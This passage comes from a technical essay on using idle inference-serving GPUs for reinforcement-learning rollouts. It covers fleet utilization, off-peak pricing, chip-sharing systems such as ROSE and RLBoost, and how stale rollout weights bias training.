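Gao and colleagues also measured idle capacity by replaying a 24-hour production trace, with the original arrival times and lengths of prompts and answers, on a model with 8 billion weights running on eight H800 GPUs. On average, the GPUs used 18.9% of their computing units and 14.3% of their memory. Decoding mostly waits for memory, so low use of the computing units alone would not show that the GPUs had spare capacity. But memory use was also low, so they evidently had room for more work.

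The experiment's 81% idle figure depends on how many GPUs the experimenters assigned to the trace, so it doesn't show that 81% of a large serving fleet is idle. On four GPUs, the same requests would have produced roughly twice the utilization. The experiment also kept all eight GPUs in service around the clock, whereas DeepSeek and Runway withdraw machines at night. Its 81% therefore includes both night-time slack and burst margin, and can't be added to DeepSeek's 18%.

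The small pool explains only part of the low figure. By the square-root rule, eight chips can safely run at about 78% utilization at peak load. If the trace followed the same daily pattern as the Microsoft trace, with load averaging 59% of its peak, average utilization would still be about 46%. The rest of the gap must come from sharper bursts, more chips than the requests needed, or the way a small model uses a powerful chip.

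DeepSeek's occupied nodes were probably much fuller. Each decoding node generated 14,800 tokens per second, while each user received 20 to 22, so a node must have been working on about 700 answers at once, or nearly 90 per GPU. A developer that runs batches this large has little spare capacity on its busy chips, and can mostly offer a training run whole machines at night. A developer that promises very fast answers keeps its batches small, which leaves more of each chip unused.

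### Selling the quiet hours

However much serving capacity is idle, rollouts have to compete for it with paying customers who can wait. DeepSeek gives those customers a reason to wait by charging twice as much in busy hours. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the peak rate applies from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday (9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing), or 35 of the week's 168 hours. A million output tokens from V4 Pro, its larger model, cost $3.96 at peak and $1.98 at other times. The smaller V4 Flash costs $1.32 and $0.66.

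Other sellers set similar prices for patience. Doubleword, a company that mainly sells inference in batches, offers the same V4 Pro model at three speeds, listed in Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*:

| Service | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Immediate answers | $3.96 |
| Intermediate tier | $2.97 |
| Batch, within 24 hours | $1.98 |

A customer who will wait up to 24 hours for results lets the seller do the work whenever chips are free, as a developer might do with rollouts. Half the full price is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a seller can earn from a token generated at a quiet hour, if there is a buyer for it.

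Income from serving customers can be large compared with the cost of the chips. DeepSeek calculated that it would have brought in $562,027 on one day in February 2025 if it had billed every token at R1's prices. That is about $103 per hour for each node in service, against $16 in rent. The company's real income was substantially lower, because its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and customers paid less at night. But even a fifth of the theoretical figure would have exceeded the rent, so a developer with enough buyers at night has good reason to serve them before it runs rollouts.

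DeepSeek evidently did not have enough buyers at the time, since it offered the night discount and still gave nodes to research. That counts against the idea that low prices alone will fill a fleet. The Next Web overlooked the discount in *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026), which described this year's surcharge as the first time DeepSeek had varied its prices by time of day.

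Off-peak pricing can also help training. If discounts moved enough demand into the night to make DeepSeek's load perfectly flat, 227 nodes could do the work of 278. The other 51 would be free around the clock instead of being recalled each morning. Research would gain the same number of chip-hours, but they would be more useful because permanently available machines can also run gradient updates if they have fast links to one another.

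### Users abroad and agents at night

Users in other time zones even out demand over the day only if there are enough of them. Runway doesn't have enough, since its traffic follows North American working hours. DeepSeek's peak hours follow the Chinese office day so closely that it charges less during the lunch break. A developer with equally many users in America and East Asia would have a much smaller daily trough, since working hours in one region fall largely at night in the other.

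Agents might fill more of the quiet hours, because an agent working on a long task keeps sending requests after its owner has gone home. DeepSeek (2026) presented its cheaper off-peak rates as a way to allow "more flexible workload scheduling", in the same announcement that promoted its models for daily agent work. If customers move work to those hours, the off-peak dip in demand will shrink. But agents were already in wide use when DeepSeek chose these prices, and it still set every peak hour within the working day. Agents that people start and supervise at their desks also add to the daytime peak.

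### Shortage

DeepSeek's prices have risen steeply this year, and the most likely reason is a shortage of chips. In May it made a 75% discount on V4 permanent, but at the end of June *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reported that V4 Pro would cost $1.77 per million output tokens in peak hours. In August, the company announced peak rates more than four times the existing ones (Fortune, *deepseek increases prices for ai services by multiple times*, 2026). Even its off-peak rate for V4 Pro, $1.98, is now higher than the peak rate it had planned in June. DeepSeek therefore gives up more revenue than it did in the spring when a rollout takes the place of a customer's request at night.

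Anthropic's shortage appears in the registration statement for its public share offering, which describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). According to the newsletter article *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the amended version of 2 November shows that the company obtained $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. This capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic buys it when demand is high and intends to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

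These short-term contracts probably run for months. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the same quarter. Either company can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A developer that rents chips by the month also pays for them overnight. If it rents them to meet afternoon demand, it may have more idle machines at 3 a.m. than before, and at a higher rent. The slack would disappear entirely only if demand exceeded capacity at every hour.

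Anthropic also has software that could help it shift chips between uses. Forlini reports that the company spent years on a "proprietary orchestration layer", which decides which work runs on which chips, including Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's, across its cloud suppliers. A developer would need something similar to send rollouts to idle serving chips. But Anthropic presents the software as a way to reduce costs and its dependence on any one supplier, which is not evidence that it moves serving chips to training at night. The Axios report, in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, is more direct.

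Downing puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers. If 18% of the serving capacity was idle, as at DeepSeek, the idle part cost less than about $550 million, or 6% of the bill. At the 41% that the Microsoft trace suggests, it cost less than $1.2 billion, or 14%. Both estimates assume that Anthropic counts idle nights as a cost of serving. If it assigns chips to research whenever researchers use them, some of the borrowed hours are already counted in the research share.

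## Running rollouts on the same chips as user requests

DeepSeek and Runway lend whole machines at night, but much of a serving fleet's idle capacity is either kept spare for bursts of requests or spread across chips that are only partly busy. A developer can use that capacity only by running rollouts on the same chips as user requests, or by returning chips to serving within seconds. Rollouts and user requests run the same computation but make different demands on a chip.

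### How rollouts differ from user requests

| | User requests | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Whenever users send them, often in bursts | In batches that the trainer launches |
| Tolerable delay | A second or so for the first token, far less for each later one | Several seconds for most rollouts, very little for the last ones in a step |
| Batch size | Small enough to keep every answer fast | As large as memory allows |
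| Duration | Mostly short | Mostly short, with a few that run many times longer |
| Repeated text | Earlier conversation, after a pause of any length | The whole history at every turn, usually within seconds |
| Weights | Fixed until the next release | New after every update |
| Model | The released one | The one in training |

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the trainer chooses its tasks, their order and the size of each batch, while a serving system must accept requests as they arrive. Rollouts are therefore easier to postpone or move when the two compete for a chip.

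How long a rollout can wait depends on when it would finish relative to the rest of its batch. In Gao and colleagues' tests for ROSE, three-quarters of the rollouts finished in the first 30% of the rollout stage, so delaying one of them by a few seconds did not lengthen the stage. Delaying the last rollouts of a synchronous step, however, delays the whole step. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 ran on 16 GPUs, the last few answers took 30% to 80% of the rollout time, with at most one answer in progress for every two GPUs. Borrowed chips are therefore most useful early in a step, and a scheduler could often return them to users well before the step ends.

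An agent's rollout sends its whole history back to the model at each turn, so it benefits from the key-value cache. Keeping the history in the cache made rollouts up to 3.4 times as fast in the ROSE team's tests on eight GPUs. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a stretch of coding rollouts in which prefill handled 97% of the tokens but took only 26% of the time. The cache occupies memory that a burst of user requests may need, and a weight update makes it out of date.

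The hardest obstacle to sharing chips is that user requests run on the released model, while rollouts need the latest version of the model in training. Neither model can use the other's weights or cache. A developer can swap one model for the other, keep both in memory at once, or rent separate chips that their owner may take back.

### Moving whole machines

Swapping is slow mainly because the new model has to load and warm up. Runway needs 20 to 60 minutes to move a node between its clusters. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reduced the handover to seconds at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that sells immediate answers, batch jobs and reinforcement learning rollouts. The software moves an idle model's weights to the server's ordinary memory without shutting down the model's program. For GLM-5.2, a large model running on eight GPUs, it freed the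 chips in about one second and restored the model in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes to start the model from scratch.

The speed of the handover largely determines how much capacity a fleet can lend. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to 1,100 GPUs and treated a service as idle after 60 seconds without a request. The fleet could lend about 38% of its GPU time if a model could wake in 5 seconds, but less than 8% if waking took 240 seconds, even with the best waiting period for each service. Both figures are upper bounds, because the calculation assumed that borrowers always had work and ignored whether the free chips were close together.

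The fleet also served rarely used models, which the team selected because they had received at most one request every 20 seconds on a reference day, although some became much busier later. A popular chatbot receives requests every minute, so its operator would first have to concentrate the traffic on fewer machines to leave others idle.

Frequent handovers interrupt the borrowed work and can delay responses to users. Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, and each GPU had to return to serving users about 99 times a day. However, 59% of the idle time fell in periods longer than an hour, so a job borrowing the GPUs would still do most of its work without interruption. In a four-hour test on one eight-GPU server, the 1% of users with the longest waits waited 10 to 11 seconds for the first token, compared with the 2 or 3 seconds MLCommons allows in its tests.

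Shi and colleagues propose guaranteeing each training job a minimum number of model copies to run its rollouts. User traffic could not reclaim these copies. Without this minimum, the trainer, which is often many times larger than one copy of the model, could sit idle while its rollouts waited for chips. User traffic could reclaim any additional copies at short notice, and their unfinished rollouts would continue on the remaining copies. The team has not yet tested this arrangement end to end.

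### Renting interruptible machines

Cloud companies sell spare GPUs at a discount on condition that they can take them back at any moment. Wu and colleagues built RLBoost to run rollouts on these GPUs and updates on a reserved cluster. A central program receives each token as soon as a GPU generates it. If the cloud company takes back a GPU, the program sends the prompt and the tokens generated so far to another GPU, which runs one prefill and continues the answer. A GPU that arrives in the middle of a step fetches the latest weights and starts work without stopping the others. The reserved cluster also generates rollouts for a short period at the start of each step, so that it isn't idle before results arrive from the other GPUs.

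The team trained models of three sizes on math problems, using 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The smaller two used 8 reserved H100s and the largest used 16. Interruptible GPUs were added and removed according to records of real availability. All results in this table are relative to the reserved cluster alone.

| Model size | Training speed with interruptible GPUs | Tokens trained per dollar with interruptible GPUs | Tokens trained per dollar with extra reserved GPUs |
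|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 1.66 | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| 14 billion weights | 1.97 | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| 32 billion weights | 1.51 | 1.28 | 0.88 |

The last column follows from Wu and colleagues' finding that a system with separate reserved GPUs for rollouts cost 45% to 75% more per token than RLBoost. Extra GPUs sped up training in either case, but they lowered its cost only when they were discounted. The reserved GPUs cost $10.47 an hour each, and the interruptible ones cost $2.66.

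This price difference is why a serving fleet could be attractive. The 14-billion-weight model ran 1.97 times as fast and produced 1.49 times the tokens per dollar, so its hourly bill was about 32%, or $27, higher, which pays for about ten interruptible GPUs. If those ten GPUs were the developer's own spare serving chips, tokens per dollar would rise by almost 97% instead of 49%, before counting electricity and any income the developer could have earned by selling the time to customers.

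The 14-billion-weight model's gain in tokens per dollar fell to 37% during the two hours with the most frequent interruptions and the fewest available GPUs. Gao and colleagues later ran a strengthened version of RLBoost through a similarly volatile period and found that interruptions and restarts wasted about 7% of GPU time. Leasing GPUs for 15 minutes at a time wasted up to 26%.

Interruptions can also distort what the model learns. Suppose a system throws away an unfinished rollout and starts again with a fresh attempt. Long answers are more likely to meet an interruption, so short ones are more likely to survive. If half of a model's answers take 10 minutes, half take 60, and a chip disappears once an hour on average at random moments, the chance of finishing without interruption is

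10-minute answer: e^(−10/60) ≈ 85%

60-minute answer: e^(−60/60) ≈ 37%.

After restarts, about 70% of the finished answers would be short instead of 50%, and training on them would push the model towards short answers for no good reason. DeepSeek describes this bias in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its rollout service logs each token as the model generates it and saves the key-value cache when another job takes the chips. The rollout later continues where it stopped, as in RLBoost. If a hardware failure destroys the cache, the service rebuilds it from the logged tokens.

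### Keeping both models on one chip

ROSE, by Gao and colleagues, instead keeps both the released model and the model in training in the memory of each borrowed serving chip, and always gives users priority. At the start of a training job, ROSE selects the serving chips whose caches have been least full recently, such as over the past hour. It then loads the model in training onto them, which takes at most five seconds.

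**Memory.** Most serving software sets aside a fixed block of memory for one model's key-value cache and takes tens of seconds to resize it. ROSE gives each model its own range of memory addresses but backs both ranges with physical memory from a shared pool, in pages of about 2 megabytes. It can therefore move memory from rollouts to users quickly by reassigning pages. At each training step, ROSE limits the rollouts' cache and keeps a reserve for users, for example 20% of the chip's memory. When user requests begin to use the reserve, ROSE immediately halves the rollouts' limit, aborts the rollouts that no longer fit and sends them to other chips. The limit stays low until the next step so that memory does not move back and forth during a burst.

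ROSE also keeps a rollout's cached history on the chip between turns, but only for about ten seconds. In the team's tasks, the next turn usually arrives within that time.

**Computing time.** Only one model computes at a time. Before it lets a rollout run, ROSE estimates how long the most urgent user request can wait. For an answer in progress,

spare time = time of the last token + target time per token − current time − predicted time for the next decoding step.

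For a prompt that is still waiting, the formula uses the prompt's arrival time, the target for the first token, and the predicted prefill time. ROSE runs rollout tokens only if they fit within the smallest spare time and leave the user reserve intact. It splits rollout prompts into chunks of, for example, 512 tokens, so that a long prompt cannot block a user for long.

Suppose the target is 150 milliseconds per token, the last token appeared 10 milliseconds ago, and computing the next one will take 30. The chip has 110 milliseconds to spare, which is enough for some rollout work. With a target of 50 milliseconds, it would have 10. The amount of training work that fits between users' tokens therefore depends heavily on the service's target time per token.

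ROSE chooses a chip for each turn of a rollout, preferring the one that still has the rollout's history in its cache. If that chip is busy, ROSE looks for room first on the training job's own rollout chips and then on the serving chips. ROSE also moves a rollout to another chip if it makes no progress for about two seconds. Compared with keeping every rollout on its first chip, choosing a chip each turn with this cache preference made the rollout stage 1.16 times as fast for the model with 8 billion weights and 1.48 times as fast for the one with 32 billion.

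A developer who uses NVIDIA's Dynamo software to spread rollouts over serving workers still has to decide which chips will hold the model being trained and what happens when user traffic surges. ROSE has memory and timing rules for both decisions.

**Weight transfer.** Each update produces a new version of the model, and the serving chips may be in another data centre. Sending the whole model is slow, but Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights did not change at all from one step to the next. They attribute this to reinforcement learning methods that deliberately keep each new version close to the last. ROSE sends only the nonzero differences and their positions, and each serving chip adds them to its existing copy, so no information is lost.

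The saving is easy to estimate. A model with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If 5% of the weights change and each change takes six bytes (two for the difference and four for its position), the update is 9.6 gigabytes. The measured times show a saving of about the same size:

| Link between the clusters | Sending all weights | Sending only changes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigabits per second | 96 seconds | 21 seconds |
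| 1 gigabit per second | 584 seconds | 89 seconds |

Training continues on the job's own chips during the transfer, so the extra time lengthened training by at most 5%. The method would lose its advantage if more than about a fifth of the weights changed at each step, because their positions take up space and the changes have to be packed and unpacked.

### What ROSE achieved

The team trained Qwen3-8B on FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing a grid of ice, and Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Training the smaller model used 16 dedicated GPUs and up to 16 borrowed serving GPUs. Training the larger one used 48 dedicated GPUs and up to 64 borrowed ones. The serving GPUs ran Qwen2.5 models of similar size and answered requests replayed from a 24-hour Microsoft trace.

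| System without borrowed chips | ROSE's throughput relative to it, 8 billion weights | ROSE's throughput relative to it, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| ROLL with GRPO | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| ROLL with DAPO | 1.42 | 3.31 |
| AReaL (asynchronous) | 1.44 | 2.69 |

The team built ROSE on the ROLL training framework. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, kept sampling until it had enough groups with mixed results, so borrowed chips helped it more than they helped plain GRPO. With GRPO, the smaller model had access to twice as many chips and trained 31% faster.

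A separate experiment better shows how much a borrowed chip contributes. Adding 4, 8 or 16 serving GPUs to eight dedicated rollout GPUs made the 8-billion-weight model's rollout stage 1.26, 1.45 or 1.69 times as fast. If speed rose in proportion to the number of dedicated GPUs, each borrowed GPU would have contributed as much as 0.52, 0.45 or 0.34 of a dedicated one. Rollouts also gain less from each additional dedicated GPU, so these figures somewhat understate the borrowed GPUs' contribution.

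The comparison with interruptible GPUs is less informative. ROSE shortened the rollout stage by factors of 1.20 and 1.26 relative to the strengthened RLBoost, but the team chose a volatile period for RLBoost. In the test with the larger model, ROSE could also borrow up to 64 GPUs, while RLBoost had at most 32 interruptible ones.

The effect on users matters as much as training speed. The next table gives response times for the slowest 1% of requests. "Switching" means that the ServerlessLLM system loaded and unloaded the two models as traffic changed. Prism also keeps several models on one chip, but it lacks ROSE's rules for users and rollouts.

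| Set-up | Rollout stage | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 billion weights: target** | | **500 ms** | **150 ms** |
| Users only | | 315 ms | 118 ms |
| ROSE | 496 s | 338 ms | 136 ms |
| Switching | 652 s | 1,166 ms | 136 ms |
| Prism | 732 s | 973 ms | 115 ms |
| **32 billion weights: target** | | **1,000 ms** | **450 ms** |
| Users only | | 716 ms | 313 ms |
| ROSE | 960 s | 838 ms | 398 ms |
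| Switching | 1,162 s | 2,426 ms | 565 ms |
| Prism | 1,301 s | 1,625 ms | 352 ms |

ROSE met every target and had the shortest rollout stage. Switching made some users wait for a model to reload, and its first-token time was more than twice the target. When each model had a fixed half of the memory, the slowest 1% of later tokens took 1.5 seconds with the smaller model and 7 seconds with the larger. With only the memory rules, which share memory in pages and cache rollout histories, these times fell to 186 and 483 milliseconds, still above the targets. Adding the rule on spare time brought them below the targets.

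Users still got slower answers than on chips that only served users. The slowest 1% of first tokens took 7% longer with the smaller model and 17% longer with the larger, and later tokens took 16% and 27% longer. The chips that only served users ran ServerlessLLM, so part of the difference may come from the software.

The targets were generous. A token every 450 milliseconds is about two tokens per second, slower than most people read. Gao and colleagues give 50 milliseconds as an example of a serving target, and MLCommons' more lenient test for GPT-OSS 120B allows 80. The chips that only served users would have missed both targets. An operator with a 50-millisecond target would run smaller batches to shorten each decoding step, and this would restore some spare time, but the tests do not show how much.

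The fleet also had far more spare capacity than usual. When the team doubled user traffic, the smaller model's rollout stage took only 15% longer and its slowest tokens took 150.1 milliseconds, just over the 150-millisecond target, while the larger model stayed within its targets. DeepSeek's decoding nodes, which handle nearly 90 answers at once per GPU, would leave much less time and memory for rollouts.

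The two models in ROSE's test were small, but they accounted for 59% of the agentic training jobs on the team's own cluster. Memory is a more serious problem for frontier models. Shi and colleagues, who decided against ROSE's approach for this reason, calculate that a 373-gigabyte model in training would take about 47 gigabytes on each of eight 141-gigabyte cards. If the released model is equally large, the space for users' caches falls from 94 gigabytes per card to 47, and each card can work on about half as many answers at once. In ROSE's test with the smaller models, both sets of weights together took only about 31 of each GPU's 80 gigabytes. A large service could accept the loss at night, when it has fewer answers in progress, but it could also lend whole machines to training then.

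Both tasks were also easier to schedule than most agent work. FrozenLake and ALFWorld respond almost instantly, so caching histories for ten seconds covered most gaps between turns. A coding agent may run tests for several minutes, so its history would leave the cache before the next turn. Keeping histories for 100 seconds instead of ten raised the slowest times to first token from 338 to 492 milliseconds, just under the 500-millisecond target.

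All the serving results come from a single trace, which the team replayed on 64 GPUs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training runs with up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for updates, so a serving fleet would have to lend thousands of chips to make a real difference at that scale. Bursts may be easier to manage in a large fleet, because it has more places to send a rollout that has to move. But thousands of borrowed chips would need new weights after every update, and the ROSE team measured its transfers with only 16 serving GPUs.

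### How much extra chips can speed up a step

Even with perfect sharing, adding rollout chips eventually stops speeding up a training step. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba, trained Qwen3-8B to fix software bugs, using eight GPUs for updates. Raising the number of rollout GPUs from 16 to 24 shortened the rollout stage by 10%, and going to 32 cut another 9% of the original time. Splitting the same number of rollouts across more chips gives each one a smaller batch, but each still has to read all the weights for every token. The team estimated that even with unlimited rollout chips, the rollout stage would take 216 seconds and the update 164, leaving the update GPUs idle about a quarter of the time.

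That limit applies to a fixed batch, so it would not constrain a developer who used the extra chips for more attempts per task, as the DAPO runs did in the ROSE tests.

To make better use of its chips, PEARL assigns each one to prefill, decoding or both, and revises these assignments as chips come and go. On a chip that does both, prefill for new turns keeps interrupting decoding, but the best arrangement depends on the load. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on 16 GPUs, separating the two phases raised throughput by 9.7% with a batch of 32 rollouts but lowered it by 6.1% with a batch of 96. Many serving fleets already separate prefill from decoding, so a developer who borrows chips from them may need to change which phase each chip runs as well as which model.

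PEARL had 16 GPUs for updates, 4 reserved for rollouts and up to 12 that came and went. It was 2.17 to 2.79 times as fast as ROLL with only the 4 reserved rollout GPUs, but that comparison favors PEARL because 4 GPUs couldn't produce rollouts fast enough to keep ROLL's trainer busy. When ROLL had a permanent set of rollout GPUs about as large as PEARL's average, PEARL was still slightly faster in every test. Interruptible chips can thus be about as useful as permanent ones if the software handles them well. PEARL was also 6% to 36% faster than the strengthened RLBoost, which had the same chips.

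A large part of PEARL's gain came from using the training job's own GPUs. The trainer often had to wait for rollouts, so its GPUs generated some in the meantime. They took about 6 seconds to switch to rollouts and 3 to 4 seconds to switch back, while a new outside chip took 67 to 85 seconds to join. With only 4 rollout GPUs, using the idle training GPUs this way roughly doubled throughput. *PlexRL* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several training jobs, which lend one another chips while they wait, and reports cutting the cost of GPU time by up to 38%. However, a job's training chips no longer sit idle once its rollouts and updates are in balance.

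### Rollouts in production

Some companies already run production rollouts on chips outside the training cluster. Cursor paid Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for many customers, to generate the rollouts for Composer 2. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the chips were in several clusters in the United States and Europe. Cursor does not say whether the same chips also answered other customers' requests or would otherwise have been idle.

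Zhu and colleagues list other examples. ByteDance's Seed team uses interruptible GPUs for rollouts, and Moonshot AI and Prime Intellect expand onto idle machines. These companies have evidently found it worthwhile to let the number of rollout chips vary, which would also be necessary when running rollouts on a serving fleet.

DeepSeek comes closest to the arrangement that Patel and AJ described. Its scheduler can take chips from any running job and give them to more urgent work, and its rollout service was built to handle these interruptions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that rollouts can stop after any token and resume without losing progress. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that such interruptions are routine. They used to be a serious problem for agents, because the program that ran the agent was on the GPU machines and was lost with them, while the sandbox survived.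 DeepSeek now runs that program outside the GPU pool, so an agent can continue from where it stopped after its chips go to another job.

DeepSeek's reports do not identify the urgent work. The company was already lending out serving nodes at night in 2025, so the return of user traffic in the morning is a plausible cause of some interruptions. Even then, whole machines would be switching jobs, whereas in ROSE a single chip holds both models.

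## Rollouts made far away and with old weights

Cursor trained Composer 2 on rollouts from the United States and Europe, so a model can evidently learn from rollouts generated in a distant data centre. But new weights take longer to reach a distant site, so more of its rollouts come from an old version of the model. A serving site may also use different chips, software or number formats from the trainer, which can make the same weights give slightly different probabilities.

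### Why late rollouts bias the update

GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in a rollout, assuming that the current model generated them. Suppose an older version of a model solved a type of problem by algebra 80% of the time and by guessing 20% of the time, while the current version uses each method half the time. A batch from the older version contains four algebra attempts for every guess, so the update is based on a mix of methods that no longer matches the model's behavior.

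The standard remedy for rollouts made with old weights is importance weighting. It multiplies each attempt's contribution by the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. IMPALA's V-trace used this ratio.

Algebra attempts get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and guesses get 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. In a batch of 100, the 80 algebra attempts then count as 50 and the 20 guesses also count as 50, which is the right balance.

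The correction makes the update noisier, because a few attempts now carry much of the weight. *PipelineRL* measures this with the effective sample size, the share of fresh rollouts that would be equally informative:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (number of rollouts × sum of squared weights) = 100² ÷ (100 × 156.25) = 0.64.

The 100 late rollouts are worth about 64 fresh ones.

A language model makes a choice at every token, so the exact weight of a rollout is a product of thousands of ratios. If each ratio were 1.001, the product over 32,000 tokens would be about 80 trillion. Trainers therefore weight each token by its own ratio and cap that ratio. PipelineRL caps it at 5, and V-trace capped it at 1. Weighting by token leaves some bias, because it ignores how likely the current model is to write the preceding text.

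The harm also depends on how much the model has changed since it wrote the rollout, which the learning rate affects as much as the number of updates does. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on mathematics problems, using GRPO without extra corrections for staleness. They sent new weights to the generator every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its scores collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

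| Updates between weight transfers | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and they collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore halved the highest safe learning rate. A developer with a slow link to its generators could use a lower learning rate, but the model would then learn less from each update.

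The boundary varies between setups. The PipelineRL paper tested a conventional system that used one version of the weights for 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The system still learned, though less steadily, where both Llama models had collapsed, but it diverged at 64 updates. It used importance weights, a larger model and different problems, any of which could explain the difference.

Some unstable runs improved at first, so a short test can miss the problem. Frequently sending new weights reduces the risk. The system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sends them after every training step, although earlier work suggests that GRPO tolerates moderate staleness when the model is changing little.

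### How much delay training has tolerated

PipelineRL reduces staleness by changing the weights while rollouts are in progress. After each update, the generator pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues every unfinished answer from where it stopped. The beginning of a long answer may therefore come from much older weights than the end.

The team, mostly at the software company ServiceNow, trained a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, using 48 GPUs for rollouts and 80 for updates. The oldest tokens were more than 50,000 samples behind the trainer, or about 49 updates of 1,024 samples each, but the effective sample size was about as high as in a conventional system that made 8 updates per batch of rollouts. PipelineRL reached the same scores about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per batch, whose speed the team partly estimated. However,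 PipelineRL's generators received weights over a fast network between chips, and a distant site would need quick transfers to benefit as much.

In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), Prime Intellect first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that its scores kept pace with synchronous training at delays of up to four steps. It then trained a model with 32 billion weights at a delay of two steps, using rollouts that volunteers' machines sent over the internet. Each step included 4,096 rollouts and eight weight updates, so the rollouts came from weights at least 16 updates old.

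The trainer did not correct for that delay. It compared each token's probability with the one computed from its own weights at the start of the step, because the probabilities from the volunteers' serving software were numerically unstable. GRPO normally limits the effect of a large ratio between the two probabilities, but not when the token belongs to a bad answer and has become much more likely. The team capped the ratio at 4 in that case after gradient spikes had made models collapse.

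The finished model scored 78.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from 76.6 for the model it started from, and 67.8 on a coding benchmark, up from 66.1. Its instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. The run is therefore better evidence that the system worked than that the delay was harmless.

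Later systems set very different limits on how old rollouts can be. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a trainer that discards rollouts more than one update old and waits if it has too few. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, tokens were five versions behind the trainer on average. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 updates in their Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 runs. Epoch AI said a lag of two to five steps was common in late 2025.

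There is a good reason to prefer the lower end. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, varied the maximum delay for an 8-billion-weight model and found that longer delays slowed learning during the first 400 updates, most clearly at a limit of eight. The researchers, mainly at ByteDance, divide a rollout's staleness into two parts:

staleness = updates during writing (averaged over the tokens) + updates while the finished rollout waits.

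Rollouts wait longer when the generator outpaces the trainer, and each update puts every waiting rollout one more version behind the current weights. A developer that used a large idle fleet for rollouts at night could therefore end up training on older data, unless it discarded the surplus or enlarged the trainer.

Li and colleagues' software discards rollouts when too many are waiting. On mathematics problems, it raised average accuracy by 18.7% over asynchronous training without such a filter in the same time. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Long answers to hard problems age more while the model is writing them, so the software considers both a rollout's age and how much the probabilities of its text have changed. When the probabilities have changed little, it reduces the penalty for time spent writing.

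Old weights can also affect an agent's environment. In one of Chen and colleagues' coding experiments, the system paused slow rollouts and resumed them later with newer weights, so the new version of the model had to continue from files that an older version had half edited. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate. Importance weights cannot fix this problem because they correct for how each token was chosen, not for the state of the sandbox.

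### Sending a trillion weights

A trillion weights at 8 bits each come to 8,000 gigabits. Sending them takes 40 seconds at 200 gigabits per second and 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10. The staleness this adds is roughly

added staleness = transfer time ÷ time per update.

The trainer in Chen and colleagues' Qwen run could compute an update in 186 seconds. At that pace, a 40-second transfer adds a delay of about a fifth of an update, and a 13-minute transfer adds about four updates. A chip that generates 20 tokens per second needs almost 27 minutes for a 32,000-token rollout, or more than eight updates. Between well-connected data centres, generation time therefore matters more than distance.

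Developers have also found ways to send far less data. After a typical reinforcement learning update, about 99% of the weights are unchanged once they have been rounded to 16 bits. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) attributes this to the small size of each update, which moves a weight by about 0.000003 at a common learning rate. A typical weight is around 0.019, where neighboring 16-bit values are about 0.00012 apart, so it would have to move some 40 times in the same direction to cross that gap. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which these small movements add up, but the generator needs a new number only when the rounded value changes.

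In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found the same pattern across several model families. Like ROSE, their software sends only the changes, and it cut traffic more than 100-fold in a live run over the internet.

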